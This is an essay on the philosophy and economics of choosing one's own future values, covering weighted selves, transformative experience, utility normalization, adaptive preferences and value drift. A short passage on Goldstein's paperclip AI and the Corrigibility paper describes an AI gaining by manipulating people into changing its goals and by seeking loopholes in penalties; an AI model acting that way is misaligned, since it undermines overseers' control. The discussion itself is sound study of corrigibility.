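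But giving all selves equal weight can imply that someone should learn to like oppression rather than work to reduce it. Suppose someone could make their society less oppressive, a result that all their selves would rate at 2. Or they could leave society as it is, which their past and present selves rate at 1, and learn to like it. With one past, one present and one future self, they should learn to like it if their future self would rate it above 4, because (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He suggests that we might give no weight to selves with impermissible values. But that would still leave milder cases in which we would say that someone had sold out.

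He therefore borrows an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that the connections between a person's selves often matter more in ethics than the fact that they belong to the same person. A self may have more weight if it is more closely connected to the present one. Selves distant in time tend to share fewer memories and beliefs with the present self, so there is reason to give them less weight.

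The sacrifices that past selves made can connect them to the present one. Blandine spent years wanting to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost all interest in music and decided to study physics. Then, on the same day, she receives a place at university and an invitation to join a band. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide based on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew compares Blandine to Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her. If Roshni leans slightly against going to university but goes because her grandmother wanted it, nobody would call that a mistake. Blandine may likewise give some weight to what her past selves wanted, since their sacrifices earned her the band's invitation.

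Suppose her past selves rate the band at 10 and physics at 2, and her present and future selves rate the band at 5 and physics at 7. She should join the band only if her past selves have more than a fifth of the weight.

This doesn't mean that every past value should count. One supposed example of past values that should count is the case of Bill, a lifelong atheist who finds himself wanting a priest on his deathbed. Pettigrew thinks Bill still has his atheist values and is merely tempted to act against them, so there is no need to consider his past values. He compares Bill with Brenda, who converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home. It seems fine for her to call a priest, because her values have changed.

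The last kind of connection is having similar values. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist, whom Pettigrew calls Pyotr. Pyotr signs away the land he will inherit to the peasants who farm it, and makes his wife Anna promise never to undo this, even if he asks her to. Years later, he has become conservative and asks her to undo it. Parfit thought Anna should refuse. If he is right, it seems the older man can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

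Giving distant values less weight also helps with Fernando. If his future self had a fixed weight, it could always prevail by caring enough about the money. The listener faces the same problem. With a fixed weight of 2/7, a future self that rated quartets at 9 would bring the score for moving to 4, and one that rated them at 20 would bring it to about 7.1. If the weight is instead 2 divided by the gap between the future rating and the present rating of 2, the score is 4 in both cases and does not rise with further enthusiasm.

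Pettigrew says the two effects balance out in this way, but only if the weight shrinks fast enough. If the weight were 1 divided by the square root of the gap, the listener should move once the gap exceeded 16.

A more general worry is that this kind of weighting counts future values least when they differ most from present ones, which is when the choice between them matters most. The result can be close to using present values alone. That seems right for Pyotr, but it would also have the person who approves of oppression keep approving of it.

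### Objections to the average

Pettigrew thinks there are few strict rules about which weights are rational. The listener should stay if f is 0.5 and move if it is 0.6, and both weights seem reasonable. In a close case like this, averaging only restates the choice they started with. They could narrow down the weights by considering things like selling out or repaying sacrifices, but that relies on ethical judgements, which someone who wanted only a theory of how to pursue their ends may not accept.

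It can also be hard to know what one's past selves valued. People may remember that an experience was painful without remembering how the pain felt, and they can misremember how much they minded it. We could average over several possible pasts, as we do over possible futures, but it is unclear why sacrifices Blandine might have made should count, since she owes something to her past selves because of what they actually gave up.

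The appeal to fairness fits Fernando's case better than the listener's. Fernando's retired self will exist whatever he decides now, and could complain if the younger Fernando ignored him. But if the listener stays in s, nobody with the tastes of c will ever exist to complain. If the listener moves to c, their earlier selves can complain, because those selves would have disliked the new life. So a listener who only wanted to be fair to everyone would stay. The listener has a reason to move only if we count the enjoyment of a self that moving would create. The average does count that enjoyment, but the analogy with a group doesn't justify counting it, since a company owes nothing to people it never hired.

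Pettigrew raises another objection, which he credits to Hild: the right choice shouldn't depend on how finely he describes the outcomes, but here it does. Suppose he is deciding whether to adopt Sophie, who is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert. As he learns more about her, the values he places on parenting an introvert and on parenting an extrovert will change, but being Sophie's parent will always have an expected utility of 2 for him, while not adopting is worth 1. If he treats being her parent as a single outcome, adopting scores 2, so he should adopt. If he considers the introvert and the extrovert separately, adopting scores 0, so he shouldn't.

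This example is weaker than it looks. His calculation includes a one in three chance that he will become certain of Sophie's temperament and be wrong. If his later beliefs come from learning about her in the normal way, the detailed calculation also gives 2. The two descriptions can still give different results in other cases, such as when his later tastes depend on facts about her that he hasn't yet discovered. He accepts that the general problem is real but thinks he can answer it.

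### When the later values are unknown

So far the listener has known that they would rate a life of quartets at 9, but in real life we often don't know what our later values will be. In her 2006 paper "Big Decisions", Edna Ullmann-Margalit discussed choices that may transform a person's values, and suggested that people ask which preferences they would prefer to have. This approach has the problems of the Utility of Utility Solution, and it may not make anyone happier. Someone might want to become a person who loves being a parent, but Luhmann and colleagues (2012) found that parents' life satisfaction falls on average and stays lower for several years.

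L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that ordinary decision theory cannot handle some of these choices. An experience is epistemically transformative if only having it can teach you what it is like, as with tasting durian for the first time. It is personally transformative if it changes your core preferences. Having a first child may be both. To decide in the usual way, we would need to assign a value to life as a parent, and Paul thinks the only authentic way to do that is to imagine what living it would be like. If we can't imagine it, we have no value to use in the calculation.

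Paul's solution is to value the discovery itself. The listener would ask whether they want to find out what loving quartets is like, whatever it turns out to be like. But they need a reason to discover this rather than what loving advertising jingles is like. The obvious reason is that loving quartets is probably better, but they aren't supposed to know that. The choice also may not be authentic by her own standard, since the listener doesn't imagine the life they are choosing.

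Pettigrew would have the listener ask other people. Suppose 60% of similar people who took lessons rate their new life at 9 and 40% rate it at 3. The listener can use the average, 6.6. Moving then scores 2 + 4.6f, so they should move only if f is above about 0.87. Paul objects that statistics about others are too coarse to show how one person will experience a life, and that relying on them isn't authentic. Isaacs objects that we can't average different people's ratings without first putting them on one scale.

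Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli proposed a way to decide even when a person has no idea what the experience will be like. Suppose 50% of the listener's decision depends on their friends' company, which entirely favours the lessons. Another 20% depends on cost, which is evenly balanced, and the remaining 30% depends on what loving quartets is like. The known considerations give the lessons 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Even if the experience counts entirely against the lessons, the alternative gets only 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. When Reuter and Messerli surveyed people about choices such as having a child, the weight they gave to the experience was usually low enough for this method to work. Paul and two colleagues replied that people may give the experience a low weight only because they find it hard to evaluate.

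There is also some evidence that transformative experiences are less special than Paul suggests. Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredict their own happiness about as often for ordinary experiences as for transformative ones. This suggests that if bad predictions make it impossible to choose rationally, many ordinary choices can't be made rationally either, though it doesn't show that we can imagine what it is like to be a parent.

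### When an experience should change one's preferences

We might also trust later values more if the person acquired them in a reasonable way. Some philosophers have tried to state rules for this. Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff, for example, start from the idea that people should change no more of their preferences than an experience requires.

A commitment-based model of preference change develops this by giving each preference a degree of commitment, which measures how hard it is to dislodge. Commitment differs from strength. Someone may only slightly prefer having $1,010 in the bank to having $1,000, yet it would take something like a religious conversion to reverse that preference. In this model, an experience suggests a new preference and has a certain intensity. The person should adopt the set of preferences that fits the suggestion while giving up as little total commitment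 as possible, but only if the intensity of the experience exceeds that commitment.

Suppose the listener's preference for simple music has a commitment of 6, and a wonderful concert with an intensity of 7 gives them a reason to prefer quartets. The listener should change, because 7 is greater than 6. But if they would also have to give up a preference for evenings at the folk club, with a commitment of 3, the total commitment is 9 and they should keep both preferences. A boring evening with an intensity of 2 shouldn't change anything. The main argument for such a rule is that people couldn't finish a degree or learn an instrument if every bad afternoon reversed their preferences.

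The model requires us to measure intensity and commitment on the same scale. We also have to measure intensity without relying on whether the person changed their mind, because otherwise we could explain any change afterwards by saying the experience must have been intense enough.

It also has trouble with the listener's lessons. If each lesson has an intensity of 1, even a hundred of them will not overcome a commitment of 6. Yet people usually acquire a taste for difficult music through repeated lessons like these. The model could allow for this if each lesson also weakened the commitment a little. But then repetition alone could overcome any commitment, and the rule would no longer help the listener tell a taste they had good reason to acquire from one they had simply got used to.

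## How to measure second-order values and compare utilities on one scale

So far we have assumed the listener's numbers. But the listener should move if their bonus for the tastes of c is 5 and stay if it is 3, so anyone using the theory needs a way to measure that bonus.

### Measuring a wish with gambles and money

The standard way to measure a person's utilities, which Pettigrew credits to Ramsey and to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is to see what risks they will take. We assign a number to their worst outcome and a higher number to their best. For any outcome in between, we look for a gamble between the best and the worst that they consider exactly as good as getting that outcome for certain.

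This also works for pairs of value state and life. In the listener's original ranking, the best pair was loving quartets and hearing them, at 7, and the worst was loving quartets but hearing only songs, at 1. If they would swap their present life for a gamble between these two only when the chance of the best is above 5/6, then their present life is worth 1 + 5/6 × 6 = 6.

Nobody can hand out tastes with known odds, so it may be easier to ask what the listener would pay. In his model of investment in taste, Hayashi measures willingness to pay in units of a generic good, one for which the agent's taste never changes. Suppose that £1,000 adds 1 to the listener's utility whatever their taste in music. With a bonus of 5, changing taste raises their utility from 6 to 7, so they would pay up to £1,000 for the new taste. With a bonus of 3, the change would lower their utility to 5, so they would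 need to be paid at least £1,000 to accept it.

If we look only at who pays for lessons, we will therefore miss every wish worth less than 4. We can avoid this by comparing two offers that lead to the same life. The listener with a bonus of 5 would want to be paid £4,000 to live the complex-music life with their present tastes, but would pay £1,000 to live it with the tastes of c. The difference of £5,000 is the value of the bonus.

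However, we can't tell from this why they would pay. Moving is also worth 7 to a listener who has no bonus but gives their later self's values a weight of 5/7, because 2/7 × 2 + 5/7 × 9 = 7. We could distinguish the two listeners by improving the quartets in a way that only someone with the tastes of c can hear. The first listener would still pay £1,000 for the taste, while the second would pay more.

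### What Ji's model would reveal

Because Ji takes preferring a preference to mean preferring to behave as if one held it, what matters in this model is the option a person chooses together with the menu they choose it from. Choosing a quartet when songs are also available is a different act from choosing it when nothing else is on. Ji scores the choice of option x from menu A as

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

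where v is the ranking the agent thinks they should ideally have, and r(A) is a reference option that sets the standard for choices from that menu. A positive score suggests pride and a negative one suggests guilt or disappointment. If there is only one option on the menu, it is its own reference and the score is 0.

The formula rests on an axiom that Ji calls Relativity, under which, for any two menus, the agent values some choice from one exactly as much as some choice from the other. Taking $10 when the alternative is nothing shows that someone cares about money, while taking $20 when they could have had $30 doesn't, although they end up with more. An agent who valued every choice from one menu above every choice from another would be judging the outcomes and not the preferences behind them.

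Suppose the listener ideally rates quartets at 5 and songs at 0. If their reference is always the best option, choosing the quartet scores 0 and choosing the song scores −5. Having a choice can't raise their score, so they should go to a hall that plays only quartets. If their reference is always the worst option, the scores are 5 and 0, so they should go to a hall that offers both and choose the quartet. If they didn't care about the music itself, their choice of hall would show which attitude they have. When the agent does care about outcomes, Ji adds the ordinary utility of x to the score.

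Ji proposes three tests. In the first, a person divides money between themselves and a stranger. They can choose a fair split of 5 each or a selfish one that gives them 6 and the stranger 4. A third option gives both more, say 6.5 each. The person expects to be selfish, so u, the ranking they expect to act on, is their own money. They would like to be generous, so v is the stranger's money. In this version of the model, the value of the reference is the highest u + v on the menu minus the highest u. Choosing the fair split over the selfish one scores 5 − (10 − 6) = 1. With all three options available, choosing 6.5 each scores 6.5 − (13 − 6.5) = 0, because that choice doesn't require overcoming selfishness.

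Such a person might secretly remove the third option beforehand and then choose the fair split, even though this leaves both people worse off. That would be hard to explain if they cared only about the money. An experimenter could also measure the value of the pride by changing the third option until the person no longer minded whether it was available. If this happened when the third option gave each person 6.5, the pride would be worth 6.5 − 5 = 1.5.

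Ji recognises a problem with this test. People may keep the better option to avoid feeling responsible for making the stranger poorer, even if they would have enjoyed the pride more. The second test therefore adds people's own reports of the pride, guilt and other feelings they associate with each choice, using a method that Bernheim and others published in 2024.

In the third test, a person about to receive money chooses who will divide it, knowing what each candidate chose in an earlier game and what else the candidate could have chosen. If the divider will choose between the fair and selfish splits, the recipient should prefer a candidate who chose the fair split over the selfish one and avoid a candidate who did the opposite. The recipient should be indifferent between candidates whose choices don't show which split they prefer, such as those who had only one option.

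This would let an experimenter check the axioms directly. But the recipient wants a generous candidate only to get more money, which an ordinary utility function can explain. Passing this test wouldn't show that people care about anyone's preferences for their own sake.

Ji's payoffs illustrate how the tests would work; they are not results. One experiment Ji cites, by Bartling and others (2014), found that people value the right to make a decision beyond what it gets them. This supports the idea that people care about the act of choosing, but wanting to decide isn't the same as wanting different preferences.

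Ji also sets aside wishes about one's own state of mind, such as the listener's wish to enjoy quartets. To measure that wish, experimenters would have to offer people something that changes what they enjoy, and check that it did. They would also have to provide the same music and company whether or not people accepted, because otherwise people might be paying for the music or company instead.

### Asking people which preferences they identify with

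We could also ask people what they want to want. In the draft paper *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences?*, Ferreira argues that the answers would be useful in welfare economics. Suppose the listener plays songs at home but chooses quartets when out with colleagues. Many economic models treat inconsistent behaviour like this as a mistake. Ferreira suggests first finding out whether the person identifies with the preferences behind it, which roughly means that they endorse them or want to act on them. If the listener identifies with both preferences, there may be no mistake. If they identify only with the preference for quartets, that is a reason to give it more weight. The same question applies to changes over time, since a person may endorse or regret a change in their tastes.

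Ferreira offers this as a refinement of existing methods. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, for example, rank one option above another only if people's choices between them don't conflict, which leaves the listener's songs and quartets unranked. Asking the listener which preference they identify with could settle the ranking without overruling any consistent choices.

One objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman's account of preference, which Ferreira discusses. Hausman thinks a preference should already take into account everything the person considers relevant. If so, the listener's willingness to take lessons already reflects their wish to love quartets, and adding the wish separately would count it twice. Ferreira points out that people may be unable to combine all their concerns into a single ranking. In that case, asking them which preferences they identify with could provide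 information that their choices don't.

Ji doubts that even complete data on people's first- and second-order preferences would settle questions about their welfare. Suppose a mother knows that if she tells her son to clean his room, he will play with his phone instead and feel guilty. If she wants only to spare his feelings, she should clean the room herself. But she might think the guilt would help him grow up. She can't learn from his preferences alone whether his feelings or his growth matters more. Similarly, an economist who knows what people identify with still has to decide how much weight to give that relative to what they enjoy.

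The answers may also be unreliable. A listener who is embarrassed by folk songs would probably tell an interviewer that they identify with liking quartets. But we also wanted to know whether that embarrassment deserves any weight.

### Why the scale matters

The bonus uses only the listener's present scale, but the weighted sum and the λ rule also use the utilities the listener would have in c, so to apply either one we need to know how the two scales compare.

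Measuring utilities with gambles puts them on what MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, calls a cardinal scale. We can compare the differences between options on this scale, but its unit and zero are arbitrary, so we can halve the utilities of c, turning 9 and 1 into 4.5 and 0.5.

This matters a great deal for the λ rule, which gives a weight of λ to present values and 1 − λ to later ones. Moving to c now scores

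2λ + 4.5(1 − λ) = 4.5 − 2.5λ

which is less than 6 for every λ between 0 and 1. With the original numbers, the listener moved whenever λ was below 3/7. If we multiply the numbers of c by anything less than 2/3, no value of λ will make the listener move, because the 9 falls below the 6 they get by staying.

The weighted sum is less sensitive. With weights of 0.3 for s and 0.7 for c, and the numbers of c multiplied by m, the lives score

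simple-music life: 1.8 + 0.7m

complex-music life: 0.6 + 6.3m

so the complex-music life stays ahead unless m is below about 0.21.

The two rules differ because the weighted sum scores both lives in both value states, so only the gap between the lives within each state affects which one scores higher. The λ rule compares a 9 from c with a 6 from s, so it also matters where each scale has its zero. If we subtract 4 from both numbers in c, the weighted sum falls by 2.8 for both lives and its recommendation doesn't change. But under the λ rule, moving now scores 5 − 3λ, which is always less than 6. Pettigrew shows that, in general, if the same selves judge every option, their scales need only a common unit, but if different options lead to different selves, the scales also need a common zero.

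We can't find the common scale from the listener's choices alone. The present self rescaled the later self's utility with Hayashi's φ, and φ(U′) = 0.25 + 0.75U′ turned c's 9 and 1 into 7 and 1. If we halve c's numbers and use 0.25 + 1.5U′ instead, we get 7 and 1 again, so the listener makes the same choices. Hayashi concludes that an outside observer can't separate the scale of the later self's utility from the way the present self rescales it. c might enjoy quartets enormously while the present self discounts that enjoyment, or c might enjoy them less while the present self gives that enjoyment more weight. We don't need to know which is true to predict the listener's choices, but the listener does need to know if they want to decide based on how much they would enjoy quartets.

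### Giving every value state an equal spread

Philosophers have the same problem with moral uncertainty. Suppose someone doesn't know whether to maximise average or total well-being, and could quadruple the population by halving the average. Doing this would be wrong under the average theory, and not doing it would be wrong under the total theory. To weigh the theories against each other, the person needs to know which wrong is worse. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* examines solutions that put utility functions on one scale by giving them all the same value of some statistic, such as range or variance.

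The simplest solution is to give every function the same range, with 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. The simple-music life then scores 1 in s and 0 in c, and the complex-music life scores 0 in s and 1 in c. The weighted sum is higher for the complex-music life if c has more than half the weight. Under the λ rule, moving scores 1 − λ and staying scores 1, so moving never scores higher. With equal ranges, the λ rule can never recommend a change to someone who already has the life they like best, because no later self can score above 1.

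Pettigrew objects that people could then change how much they value things just by imagining things. If Michael keeps thinking of worse and worse nightmares, each one becomes his new 0, and the value of a lemon ice cream goes up. Suppose the listener thinks of a third life, spent next to a building site. In s they rate it at −34, but in c they mind the noise less and rate it at 1. The range of s is now 40, so the gap of 4 between songs and quartets shrinks to 0.1, while the gap in c is still 1. The weighted sum now favours quartets as long as c has more than about 9% of the weight, although the listener feels the same about songs and quartets as before.

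*Statistical normalization methods* tentatively recommends giving every function the same variance instead. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it depends on all the options, not just the two extremes. Suppose one person likes five of ten kinds of music equally and is indifferent to the rest, while another likes only fado. Equal ranges give both people a gap of 1 between music they like and music they don't. Equal variances make the fado lover's gap about 1.7 times as large as the other's. This seems fair if we want both to have an equal say overall, because the fado lover has a stake in fewer choices.

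However, the building site still distorts the result. This table gives the conditions under which each rule favours quartets. For equal variances, the table also sets the mean of each value state to 0, because the λ rule needs a common zero.

| How we set the scale | Weight c needs in the weighted sum | When the λ rule favours moving |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | Above 1/3 | λ below 3/7 |
| Numbers of c halved | Above 1/2 | Never |
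| Equal ranges, two lives | Above 1/2 | Never |
| Equal ranges, with the building site | Above about 9% | Never |
| Equal variances, with the building site | Above about 9.5% | λ below about 0.73 |

Utilities can also be normalized using other statistics. One method in *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, fixes the maximum and the mean, and Sen suggested setting the worst option at 0 and the sum of the utilities at 1. To make the choice less arbitrary, *Statistical normalization methods* gives two formal versions of the principle that every theory should have an equal say. Normalizing to equal variance follows from reasonable assumptions under both versions, while each of the other methods follows under at most one.

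We also have to decide which options to include. If we include only those available in the present choice, the advice can be cyclic. Suppose a listener gives equal weight to three value states. One ranks songs above quartets above opera, another quartets above opera above songs, and the third opera above songs above quartets. When only two options are available, normalization gives each value state the same gap between them, so the majority wins. The listener should choose songs over quartets, quartets over opera, and opera over songs. *Statistical normalization methods* proves that every method of this kind can lead to such cycles. It therefore argues for including all the choices the agent might face, weighted by their probability. This avoids the cycles, but the advice about quartets then depends on how likely the listener was to face other choices.

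These methods also assume away some real differences. If a pill halved the strength of all the listener's preferences, giving every value state the same range or variance would make the listener seem to care as much after taking it as before. Equalising the spreads may be reasonable for moral theories, if each deserves an equal say. But the listener wants to know whether they would care more about music in c than they do now, and equalising fixes the answer before we have learned anything about the listener.

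### Looking for something that stays the same

Another approach is to look for outcomes to which both value states give the same value. Jacob Ross proposed this for moral theories. Two theories about rights may disagree about how bad violations are and still agree about outcomes in which nobody violates any rights. If they agree on the values of two such outcomes, and those values differ, the two shared values fix the unit and the zero of the common scale.

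Pettigrew thinks this won't work for a changing person. Suppose Aneri joins the police and says she values chocolate ice cream as much as ever. A complete description of an outcome in which she eats chocolate ice cream also includes her job, and she now values being a police officer more than she did. So the value she gives the whole outcome has changed, though she may still prefer chocolate to vanilla by the same amount.

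This is still enough to fix the unit. Suppose getting chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla adds 0.5 to the listener's utility in s and 1 in c. If they care about the difference equally in both states, we should halve c's numbers. The weighted sum then favours quartets if c has more than half the weight. But the λ rule also needs a common zero, which the ice cream comparison doesn't determine. If we leave the 4.5 for quartets as it is, the listener should never move, whereas if we add 4 to all of c's numbers, they should move when λ is below about 0.38.

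Pettigrew's own solution is to compare changes in value with differences in value. Suppose the listener has taken the lessons and now loves quartets. They judge that quartets have gone up in value by as much as their old self valued a life of songs over a life of silence. If songs were at 6 and silence at −1, that difference was 7, so quartets have risen from 2 to 9. They also judge that songs have gone down by as much as their old self valued songs over talk radio. If talk radio was at 1, that difference was 5, so songs have fallen from 6 to 1. These two judgements are enough to fix both the unit and the zero.

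People seem able to make rough comparisons of this kind, but the listener needs the answer before taking the lessons. The listener could ask people who have already made the change, but those people may not remember how much they used to like songs, and they may now use the scale differently. Pettigrew notes that some people who suffer a calamity report lower well-being at first but later report about the same level as before. One possible explanation is that they value their situation less than before but now compare it with worse possibilities. A quartet lover who says "9" might have changed their standards in a similar way.

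### Letting the listener judge the scale

We can also treat the common scale as a value judgement, which the listener makes by comparing whole lives, each taken together with the tastes of the person living it. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a method like this for comparing different people's utilities. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri imagines being each of her friends in various situations and says which gambles over these possibilities she would accept. As long as she respects each friend's own ranking of the situations, her answers put all of her friends' utilities on one scale.

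The listener can do the same with s and c. Suppose they compare their present life with a gamble in which they will have the tastes of c and hear either quartets or only songs. The original first-order utilities are 6 for the present life, 9 for quartets and 1 for songs. With these numbers, the present life and the gamble are equally good if the chance of quartets is 62.5%, because 1 + 0.625 × 8 = 6.

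But the answer depends on who makes the comparison. In the original ranking of pairs, the listener in s would want a chance of 5/6, while the listener in c would be satisfied with 1/4. Paul would add that the listener in s can't make the comparison properly, because they don't know what it is like to love quartets. And if their answer includes how much they want to have the tastes of c, it isn't a neutral measure of how much they would enjoy quartets.

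The listener may not need an exact answer. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the weighted sum favours quartets even if the true numbers for c are only a quarter of those in the table. The λ rule with λ at 0.3 is much more fragile, since cutting the numbers for c by 15% is enough to reverse its result. A listener who thinks the 9 could just as well be a 7 can therefore trust the first result but not the second.

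## How choosing one's values goes wrong

A listener can get every measurement right and still receive terrible advice, because some changes of values score well without making anything better.

### Values that anything satisfies

Suppose a pill would make the listener impossible to disappoint. Let e now stand for the resulting value state, which gives 10 to every life, whether it is full of songs, quartets or the noise of a building site. If the listener takes the pill and carries on with the simple-music life, the λ rule, which mixes present and later values, scores this at

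6λ + 10(1 − λ) = 10 − 4λ

Staying in s scores 6, so the rule ranks the pill above staying for every λ below 1. It also ranks the pill above music lessons, since moving to c scores 9 − 7λ. But the listener would hear the same songs as before, so the whole gain comes from rating the same life more generously. Agents that judge by the utility function they will hold later, like the hedonistic chess player, have this problem in its purest form.

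The calculation also overstates the pill's value, because it assumes the listener will go on playing songs, and someone in e has no reason to. If songs and quartets become equally likely, the pill scores 10 − 6λ, and a listener with a λ above 2/3 should refuse it. If the listener ends up beside the building site, which scores −34 under s, the pill scores 10 − 44λ, and a listener with a λ above 1/11 should refuse it.

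The philosopher Simon Goldstein ran into the same problem when he applied Pettigrew's average to machines. He imagines an AI that values each paperclip at 1 and has made 500 of them. It can either make 500 more or switch to making 500 staples, and if it switches, it will value each staple at 10. Keeping its goal is worth 1,000. Switching is worth 500 by its present values and 5,000 by its later ones, which averages 2,750, so it switches. Goldstein wanted this result because he was looking for an AI that lets people change its goals. But the same AI would also gain by coming to value each paperclip at 10, or by manipulating people into making that change for it.

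We could block the pill by giving the listener a negative bonus for being in e. The bonus has to be below −4(1 − λ), which is −2 when λ is 0.5. But a stronger pill, after which every life scores 100, would need a bonus below −47, so no single number works for every pill. We could instead penalise any utility function that ranks no life above another, but a function that gives 10 to every life except one, and 9.99 to that one, would escape this penalty. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar objection to penalties for deception. The agent still has its original incentive, so the penalty mostly encourages it to look for something the wording doesn't cover.

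We could also give e no weight. The pill then scores 6, the same as staying, as long as the songs continue. Goldstein reaches a rule like this by finding the weights that would leave an agent indifferent to a change. For the staples, 1,000 = 500λ + 5,000(1 − λ), so λ is about 0.89, and if each staple were worth 100 it would be about 0.99. For the pill, 6 = 6λ + 10(1 − λ), so λ = 1, which leaves e with no weight. But the same method gives a λ of 3/7 for the lessons, which makes them no better than staying either. Because the method picks weights that cancel the gain from every change, the listener can't use it to tell a good change from a bad one.

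Pettigrew suggests giving less weight to more distant values. If the later self's weight is 2 divided by the gap between the two ratings, the pill scores 6 + 2/4 × 4 = 8, and so does the stronger pill. This weighting stops the attraction from growing with the pill's strength but doesn't remove it.

Equalizing variances removes the incentive to become easy to please, but creates one to become a fanatic about the life one already has. If we also set the mean of each value state to 0, every life scores 0 in e, because e gives all lives the same utility. With the three lives from before, including the building site, songs then score about 0.82 in s and quartets about 1.41 in c. The pill scores 0.82λ, which is worse than staying, and the lessons are still worth taking when λ is below about 0.73. But if a value state gives 10 to songs and 0 to everything else, songs score about 1.41 in it after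 rescaling, so adopting it beats staying for every λ below 1.

The ranking of pairs avoids all this, because the listener in s decides what (e, simple) is worth. If the idea of loving the noise of a building site as much as any song repels them, they might give it a 3. The trouble comes from rules that use numbers from a later value state regardless of whether the listener in s respects the judgements they would make in that state.

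A negative bonus is therefore principled if it expresses something the listener cares about, such as being able to tell good music from bad, but a mere patch if we chose it only because the total came out wrong. A patch can also do harm. Plenty of people would like to be a little easier to please, and some of them are probably right, but a general penalty on contentment would discourage them from learning to enjoy what they have.

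### Values bent to fit poor options

In an old fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called preferences like this adaptive, meaning that they change unconsciously to fit the available options. He contrasted them with character planning, in which people know what they can't have and deliberately shape their wants accordingly. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), Colburn agrees that only adaptive preferences are objectionable in themselves, but thinks Elster didn't successfully explain how the two differ.

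Suppose someone with the tastes of c lives in a town whose only concert hall closes, leaving them only songs to hear. That life is worth 1 to them. If they acquire the tastes of s, the λ rule scores the same life at λ + 6(1 − λ) = 6 − 5λ, which is more than 1 for every λ below 1. The rule gives the same result whether they planned the change or it happened gradually without their noticing, so the score can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

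According to Elster, adaptation usually means valuing what is out of reach less, while planning means valuing what is within reach more. After a concert hall closes, one listener might lower the value she places on quartets from 9 to 0 and leave songs at 1. Another might raise songs from 1 to 6 and leave quartets at 9. Both are now somewhat more at peace, but if the hall reopens, only the second will go back. Restoring the missing option, or just imagining its return, is therefore a useful way to tell adaptation from planning. Colburn, however, treats the contrast as a typical symptom rather than a definition.

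Colburn finds three possible definitions in Elster and rejects them all. Having causes doesn't distinguish adaptation from planning, because planning has causes too. Being unconscious isn't enough to make adaptation bad, because hardly anyone decides to be hungry or sleepy. The third definition is that planning lets second-order preferences shape first-order ones. Colburn objects with Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient preferences. If she has that second-order preference only because her society offered her no other life, it is itself a case of sour grapes. A listener's bonus for a new taste could be sour grapes too.

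Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences have a covert explanation, one that would stop being the explanation if the person knew about it. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour if he realises that he believes it only because they are out of reach. Colburn compares this to a cinema that makes people want ice cream by flashing advertisements too briefly for them to notice. Character planning doesn't depend on ignorance in this way. The listener could even hire a hypnotist to change their tastes by hidden means, as long as they openly decided to do so.

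This suggests telling the listener that they stopped liking quartets in the month the hall closed. If learning this undermines their new opinion, they should drop it. If they can now say what they enjoy in songs, they have found another reason for it, but people are good at finding reasons after the fact. Someone who openly teaches themselves to want very little because they have been denied so much would also pass the test, a worry that Colburn attributes to David Zimmerman.

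It therefore helps to work out how hard the missing option would be to obtain before giving it up. If travelling to a hall in another city took 3 off the value of a life of quartets, that life would still be worth 9 − 3 = 6 to the listener, which is better than 6 − 5λ for any λ above 0. After adapting, the listener would value the same life at 2 − 3 = −1, and would then have no wish to travel or to campaign for the hall to reopen.

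### Drift by small steps

Goldstein also proposes using present values alone to judge changes that take a lot of effort, and using the average only for easy changes. He admits that many easy steps can add up to a hard one. A long series of small changes can cause trouble even for someone who judges every step by their present values.

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with a story about Gandhi. He would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. But suppose he is offered a million dollars, which he can give to charity, for each pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. He might decide to take five and stop at 95% of his original pacifism. But the 95% Gandhi then decides whether to take a sixth, and because he minds violence slightly less, he is happy to go down to 90%. The 90% Gandhi is happy to go down to 85%,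 and so on until he is killing people in the streets. Each Gandhi approves of the next few pills, even though the original would be horrified by the result.

The listener can drift in the same way. Suppose tastes again run from 0 to 10, and a listener with taste t would ideally have taste 2 + 3t/4. A listener at 0 wants to be at 2. Once there, they want to be at 3.5, then at about 4.6, and so on towards 8, where they would be content to stay. But 8 is 6 points away from the taste they wanted when they were at 0, and 0 is only 2 points away, so at the start they would rather stay at 0 than end up at 8.

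We can spot drift by comparing the final values with the original ones, as well as each step with the one before. Gandhi and the listener can foresee where they will end up, unlike the paperclip machine that came to hate paperclips.

Refusing every pill would be safe but would give up a lot of good, since the first few pills do little harm. The post recommends fixing a limit in advance at a Schelling point, an arbitrary point that people treat as special because it makes a natural dividing line. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. He could also give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. The pills don't change the friend's values, so the limit no longer depends on what the later Gandhi wants.

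The penalty has to outweigh everything Gandhi could earn by taking more pills. The threat of losing possessions worth $3 million would deter him from taking one more pill, but he would lose them only once, so it wouldn't deter him from taking five more for $5 million. The penalty must also be something he will still care about. And the friend has to be hard to persuade, because the 95% Gandhi will have good reason to try.

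Without a friend, whether the limit holds depends on what the listener thinks will happen if they break it. Suppose the listener loses 1 for each point by which their taste misses their ideal. At 2, they lose 1.5 by keeping to the limit. If they break it, they lose nothing if they can stop at 3.5, but 4.5 if they slide to 8. They should break it if they think a new limit at 3.5 has more than a 2/3 chance of holding.

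At 0, the same listener had to decide whether to start. Not starting meant a loss of 2, stopping at 2 meant no loss, and sliding to 8 meant a loss of 6, so they should have started only if the first limit had more than a 2/3 chance of holding. The threshold for replacing the limit later is also 2/3. A listener who trusts all limits equally and has good reason to start will therefore have equally good reason to replace the limit later.

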